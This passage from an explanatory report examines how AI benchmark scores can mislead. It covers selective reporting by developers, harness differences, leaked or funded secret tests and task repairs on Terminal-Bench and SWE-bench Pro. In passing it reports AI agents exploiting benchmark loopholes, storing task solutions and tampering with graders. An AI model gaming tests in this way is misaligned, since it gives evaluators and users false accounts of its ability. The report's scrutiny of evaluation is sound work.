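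Under the organisers' new rules, an agent that exploits a loophole on its own loses credit only for that run. If the submitter changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, the organisers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the submitter may try again. They rescored ForgeCode's affected runs to zero and left the entry up. Submitters must now provide a transcript of every passing run. An AI judge reads the transcripts, and submitters can challenge its verdict.

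Transcripts would have made some of these cases easier to find. Stein and colleagues identified the ForgeCode case from transcripts alone, but somebody found OB-1's stored solutions by reading its code. A submitter who runs the test also produces the transcripts, and a dishonest one could edit them. Requiring the agent's code as well would expose some of the cheating that transcripts miss, but companies with closed products may refuse to share it.

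### What companies choose to report

Most people first see a new model's scores in an announcement by its developer, who chooses which benchmarks to include. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each leads on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can publish an accurate table showing only its model's ten wins. Readers can't see the omitted results, just as Arena's visitors can't see the private variants.

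Companies also choose the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts. Morph, a software vendor, compared two sets of SWE-bench Pro results in September 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score, 61.5%, in the standard setup used by Scale AI, which runs the official leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score among those reported by developers, 89.9%. The 28-point gap doesn't show how much developers exaggerate their results, because the scores are for different models. But a reader comparing them could easily mistake a difference in setup for a difference in ability.

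A prominent leaderboard also affects what companies work on. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* describes how the company, expecting its everyday agent to do well, assigned an engineer to run it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An engineer in that position could raise the score by fixing faults the test reveals, which can also help ordinary users, or by tuning the agent to quirks of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

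Developers can have legitimate reasons for leaving out a benchmark. OpenAI, for example, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and published its reasons, which other developers could check. An unexplained omission is harder to interpret, especially if a developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model.

### What independent re-runs add

An outside evaluator can run every model on the same tasks with the same settings and publish the bad results along with the good ones, so the developer doesn't choose what to report. An outside evaluator can also correct scores by repairing faulty tasks. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared 19 agents on the old and new versions, scores rose by up to 12 points. The order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean no change). Agents of very different ability will keep their order under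 almost any reasonable test, so the high correlation supports broad comparisons but doesn't rule out swaps between agents with similar scores near the top.

A leaderboard can also list the same model in more than one harness, which lets readers see when a company's harness accounts for its model's lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.1% in the default harness, Terminus-2. Each score has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference between Google's harness and the default was 0.4 points.

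Re-running a complete agent wouldn't expose every kind of cheating. An evaluator who ran OB-1 with its 48 stored solutions would probably have got about the same high score as OpenBlock did. Testing the underlying model in a neutral harness would have excluded the solutions, but it would no longer have tested OB-1. In February 2026, simonw (*Terminal Bench 2.0*, 2026) loaded 10,947 published pass-or-fail results from 27 submissions into a database that anyone could have used to compare agents task by task, but such records don't show where a solution came from. Transcripts often do, and Hamin and Edelman encourage evaluators to describe how they reviewed them when they publish a score.

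## Do secret or regularly replaced tests solve the problem?

Keeping tasks secret protects the answers, but it also stops outsiders from noticing that a task is broken. Replacing tasks regularly avoids that drawback, but somebody has to keep writing and repairing new ones. The companies whose models are tested often pay for that work.

### Who gets to see the tasks

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzle games without instructions, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games, but it sends them to AI companies' servers, where most leading models run. It keeps the fully private games for a competition and gives them to very few partners. A company that won't hand over its model can't have it tested on a fully private set, because sending the games to the company's servers would make them semi-private.

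Having a third party run the test doesn't solve this, because the evaluator still has to send the questions to the developer's servers. It does stop the developer from choosing which results to publish, and the developer normally doesn't have the answers.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has published only twelve of them. But OpenAI paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50, which are held out and for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

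Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, the model that set a record on the test. The Decoder reports that most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI keeps that agreement, a developer with the answers can privately score every version of a model and develop the best one further. Besiroglu also called the holdout set "unseen-by-OpenAI", but in its statement Epoch AI promises only that OpenAI won't see the solutions, and a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. If a model solves half of 50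 problems, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the holdout would reveal only a large unfair advantage.

SWE-bench Pro has two hidden sets of tasks, only one of which uses private code. Deng and colleagues published 731 tasks from 11 repositories and held back 858 from 12 other public repositories, so that they can check later whether models have overfitted to the public tasks. The code and fixes for these held-out tasks are online, so a model may have memorized them. Only the task descriptions and the selection of tasks are secret. The remaining 276 tasks, the commercial set, come from 18 startups' private code, and Deng and colleagues publish scores on these but not the tasks.

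A test that experts write from scratch also starts out private, so its answers can't be in older training data. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it pointed to GDPval, its own test of professional work, as an example. But OpenAI also tests its own models on GDPval, so other companies have to trust that OpenAI's developers didn't benefit from knowing the tasks.

### What a gap between public and private scores proves

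Models score lower on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks than on its public ones. These four used the same harness on both sets. The public scores come from Deng and colleagues' leaderboard, and Morph lists the commercial ones:

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
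| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

It is tempting to read each drop as the amount by which leaked tasks had raised the public score. But if nobody has seen the private tasks, the gap has two parts:

public score − private score = extra difficulty of the private tasks + gain from leaked public tasks

Deng and colleagues describe the commercial tasks as harder. Agents' success rates also range from under 10% to over 50% across repositories, and the two sets share no repositories. The drops could therefore occur even if no tasks had leaked.

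Comparing models with each other removes the difficulty they share. GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6, which might mean that it had memorized more public tasks. But the published margins of error imply a margin of about 10 points on that difference, so it only just exceeds what chance would produce. It is also the largest difference among six possible pairs, which makes it weaker evidence. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 is worse at the kind of code that startups write.

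Some apparent gaps between two sets of tasks come from differences in how the tests were run. Morph's table lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones, a difference of 27 points. But when Deng and colleagues first compared the two sets, GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%, a difference of only 8 points. The higher public score seems to come from a later run with looser limits, which nobody repeated on the commercial tasks.

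For ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public ones. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and accepts a difference of up to 15 points as normal. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, fit the older description. If a new model scored 10 points higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones, the difference would be normal under the current policy, but it would suggest a leak if the older description is right.

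ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time, reasoning that a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. This assumes the public tasks are easier. If they are harder, a leak would widen the gap. The gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets, even if nothing has leaked.

A builder can make the public and held-out sets equally hard on average by writing all the tasks first and choosing the public ones at random. Both sets also need to be large enough for a leak of the public tasks to show up as a clear gap between a model's two scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a coding benchmark written by working engineers, has 24 public tasks and 76 held-out ones. For a model that solves about 65% of them, pass-or-fail scoring with one run per task would give a margin of error of about 22 points on that gap. The benchmark's partial credit and five runs per task would narrow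 the margin, but a leak that raised the public score by five points could still go unnoticed.

When the public and secret sets are matched, a developer who trains on tasks like the public ones is also preparing for the secret ones. ARC Prize encountered this problem with its earlier puzzles and made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. The private games are now harder to prepare for, but a gap between public and private scores is also very hard to interpret.

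### How secrecy wears out

Every test of a commercial model exposes the secret tasks again. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the data, and it turns off web search so that a model can't put part of a task into a search query. It still acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the same warning about the 120 semi-private puzzles in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, and describes only that version's 120 fully private puzzles as "theoretically free from leakage".

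The risk of leaking a secret test adds up when evaluators run it on many models at many settings. If each run had an independent 1% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is invented, and real risks aren't independent, since a company that handles data carelessly once will probably do so again. But a secret test still becomes less safe over the years if evaluators use it on every new model.

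A secret test can lose value even if no task leaks. If a developer submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, as on Arena. With 276 tasks and ten equally good versions that each solve about half of them, the best score could be up to 4.6 points too high. ARC Prize therefore warns companies in its policy not to treat its evaluations as a development tool.

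Developers can also train a model for a secret test by using imitations of it. They can have a model generate puzzles in the same format, check the solutions with a program and train on those that pass, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning transcript from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, but Gemini wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC's puzzles.

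This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but not that any secret task leaked, because hundreds of public puzzles use the same code. The transcript also doesn't show how much the training raised Gemini's score.

### Faults that outsiders can't find

On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a repaired version of FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% of the original problems had contained errors. People had been quoting scores on this test for well over a year, and almost nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have checked the problems.

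Secrecy probably didn't cause the errors, since OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken too. But outsiders can't audit the 1,134 hidden tasks, which Deng and colleagues built by a similar process, because they can't read them. If the fault rate is the same, about 83 of the 276 commercial tasks are broken, which alone could account for much of the difference between some models' scores.

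When a benchmark's tasks are public, outsiders inspect them for free. Morph describes several reports that outsiders filed about SWE-bench Pro. One concerns a task from the music server Navidrome, where the instructions require a function to return an empty value but the hidden test checks for the value "1". Another describes a fault in the software that runs the tests. If a project's test suite took more than 60 seconds, the connection could time out, and the software recorded the task as a failure without any error message. Many of the Go and JavaScript projects have test suites that long.

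Terminal-Bench's team found similar faults when it reviewed tasks from more than 30 open benchmarks for a combined collection. Reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In GAIA2, for example, a program meant to trigger events in a simulated world never did, and every attempt ran out of time. Such a task looks extremely difficult from its scores alone, so broken tasks are probably more common among the hardest candidates and make up less than a third of a benchmark as a whole.

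Secrecy also prevents outside analysis of the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of item-by-item results, covers only the 25 public games because ARC Prize publishes just total scores for the other 110. An independent panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's policy and methods but doesn't check every test result.

The owner of a secret test could still publish more about it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The owner could publish most of this without giving away the tasks, though listing a hidden requirement might reveal part of the answer. Readers would still have to trust whoever did the audit.

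### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, keeps its tasks public and revises them. Version 2.0 was introduced on November 7, 2025, as a harder and better verified successor (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Buchanan and colleagues later found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks and released the repaired set as version 2.1.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that nine of the 28 tasks depended on something outside the environment that had since changed. The builders had frozen the software in each environment, but agents with internet access could still download newer versions of other things. Eight tasks allowed so little time, memory or processing power that even the reference solution sometimes failed. In the remaining tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. In one, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests treated it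 as Spark SQL, a different dialect.

These are five of the 14 combinations of model and harness that Snorkel AI compares:

| Model and harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus-2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
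| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminus-2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

All 14 combinations together gained an average of 4.8 points. Those that used a company's own harness gained about 7, while those that used Terminus-2, the benchmark's default, gained about 2.5. The repairs therefore changed which harness looked better for Opus 4.6.

The order of Buchanan and colleagues' 19 agents barely changed (a correlation of 0.958). It changed more among Snorkel AI's 14 combinations (a correlation of about 0.91), where the top two swapped places and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose from seventh to fourth.

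The repairs don't explain every change in score. Snorkel AI reports two scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on version 2.1 with Terminus-2: 70.7% in this comparison and 65.6% in its main table. When scores for the same setup can differ by five points, a change of one or two points after a repair is little evidence that the repair affected the score.

The faults also wasted money. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks went toward work that proved solvable in version 2.1.

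### Rerun, regrade or reuse

By mid-2026, many tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become too easy for the leading models, whose scores were bunched together. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has a new set of 74 harder tasks in seven fields. Before accepting each task, reviewers tested it with the reference solution, honest agents and an agent that tried to cheat. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. The margin of error on that gap also grew, because version 3.0 has fewer tasks and its scores are nearer 50%. But it grew by only about a quarter, so the new version separates the two models better.

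Version 3.0 also separates the agent from the grader. When the agent stops, the platform copies its finished work, such as a program, a database or a musical score, into a new container, where the grader runs. The agent therefore can't affect the grader by tampering with the first container. This is the natural fix for isolation failure, one of the flaws that BenchJack exploited most successfully, but it doesn't help if the grader's tests are too weak.

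Saving the finished work also means that the organisers can grade it again later. Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced a numbering system based on this. A version number has three parts, and the part that changes indicates what should happen to old results:

| Part that changes | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Rerun the agents | New tasks, clearer instructions or more memory |
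| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Regrade the saved work | A test that had rejected correct solutions |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Reuse the scores | A correction to the documentation |

If the username bug were a Terminal-Bench task, telling agents which markers to use would require a rerun, because they might then write a different fix. Loosening a test that accepts only the programmers' exact pattern would require only regrading, because the agents never saw the test. Regrading costs far less, since nobody has to pay to run the model again. Under this system, a jump from version 3 to 4 doesn't necessarily mean a harder benchmark, although it usually did before.

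Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. The organisers removed two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to attempt them, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were saturated. They count a task as saturated only if every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solves it in all five attempts. In total, 27 of the 74 tasks needed repair or removal, even after a review designed to catch such problems.

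Removing saturated tasks lowers every score but doesn't change the order. Suppose one agent solves 40 of 74 tasks and another solves 30, scoring 54.1% and 40.5%. Without two tasks that both always solve, they score 52.8% and 38.9%. The gap between them has grown slightly. Neither agent has become worse, but someone comparing old scores with new ones could mistake the change for a decline.

Scores from different versions are therefore a poor guide to progress. Snorkel AI lists top scores of 42.7% on version 3.0 (Claude Opus 5) and 64.8% on version 4.0 (Claude Opus 5.5). The newer model is probably better, but version 4.0 has repaired tasks and longer time limits.

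### How quickly tests age

ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC benchmark, remained useful from 2019 to 2024, but ARC-AGI-3 lasted about eight months. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ARC-AGI-3 score of any leading model, 0.5%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's context settings and 70.3% in the standard harness. ARC Prize plans to replace its benchmarks about once a year, which is no longer fast enough.

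Part of the speed comes from how ARC-AGI-3 counts. For each level of a game, it compares the agent's number of actions with that of a good human player:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game makes up only a fifteenth of the score. An agent that finished just the first level of every such game, using five times as many actions as the human, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.3%. If it finished every level with twice as many actions, it would score 25%, and with 20% more actions, 69%. Scores stay near zero until an agent can finish most levels, then rise steeply as it becomes more efficient. The jump from under 1% to 70% in the standard harness was a real and very large improvement, but the formula makes it look more sudden than it was.

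OpenAI reports that the top score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues reported the starting score, for GPT-5, at the benchmark's launch. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on their leaderboard, so looser limits or other settings added about 18 points without a new model, nearly a third of the 57-point rise. Some of the rest may come from memorized fixes or from answers that agents found in the repositories' history.

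In September 2026, Scale AI released a revised public set, SWE-bench Pro V2. Morph, citing Scale's documentation, reports that it has 642 validated tasks from 11 repositories, down from 731 tasks. The agent now works offline, and the grader checks its patch in a fresh environment, which makes tampering with the grader harder. The reference solutions pass on all 642 tasks, so each task has at least one accepted solution, but the grader could still reject other correct ones.

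Scale removed only 89 tasks, although OpenAI thought about 30% of the benchmark, or about 220 tasks, was broken. Scale repaired many of the others instead. Frontier models now solve about 99% of V2, so it was nearly saturated when it came out. Many of the earlier failures evidently came from faulty tasks, but the 99% may also include some memorized solutions, because the original tasks had been public for a year and their fixes for longer. Scale has marked 51 tasks as a hard subset, which may be more useful for comparing leading models.

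The version change is also easy to miss. A program that downloads the benchmark without specifying a version now gets the 642 new tasks, while older scores are based on the 731 original ones.

### Who pays for upkeep

Repairing and rerunning a benchmark costs much more than putting a file of questions online. ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but the totals it published for GPT-6 Astra reached nearly $50,000 at one setting. Either the limit has exceptions or those totals cover more than the semi-private games. Few universities could afford many such runs.

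AI companies often help fund the benchmarks that test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the sponsors of Terminal-Bench 3.0, along with several firms that sell data or computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped pay for the leaderboard runs on version 4.0, as did the Laude Institute, which hosts the project. More than 100 people contributed tasks or reviews to version 3.0.

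Funding can influence a benchmark without anyone changing a score, because maintainers constantly make judgements that help some models more than others. Dropping tasks that models refuse, for example, helps the companies whose models had refused them. Terminal-Bench set the resource limits in version 4.0 using a method Anthropic had published, and Gian Segato, who devised the method, also ran the calibration. Both decisions are defensible, and the generous limits should help every slow agent. Because the tasks, the repairs and the discussions behind them are public, a rival company can check them and object.

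Outsiders can't inspect a secret test, so they have to rely on the rules of the organisation that runs it. ARC Prize takes donations and free computing from AI companies but discloses them, gives sponsors no access to its hidden tasks, and doesn't delay results at their request. Staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. The rules can still favour large companies. ARC Prize tests a commercial model only if its developer earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that such a company has too many customers to tune its model for one benchmark.

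FrontierMath had weaker protection because OpenAI, which funded it, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. The evidence doesn't show that this raised OpenAI's scores, but it gave OpenAI an advantage that its competitors couldn't check and that the public didn't know about at first. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose funding and access from the start. It could also publish every company's scores on the holdout problems separately. An unusually large drop for OpenAI's models would be a warning sign.
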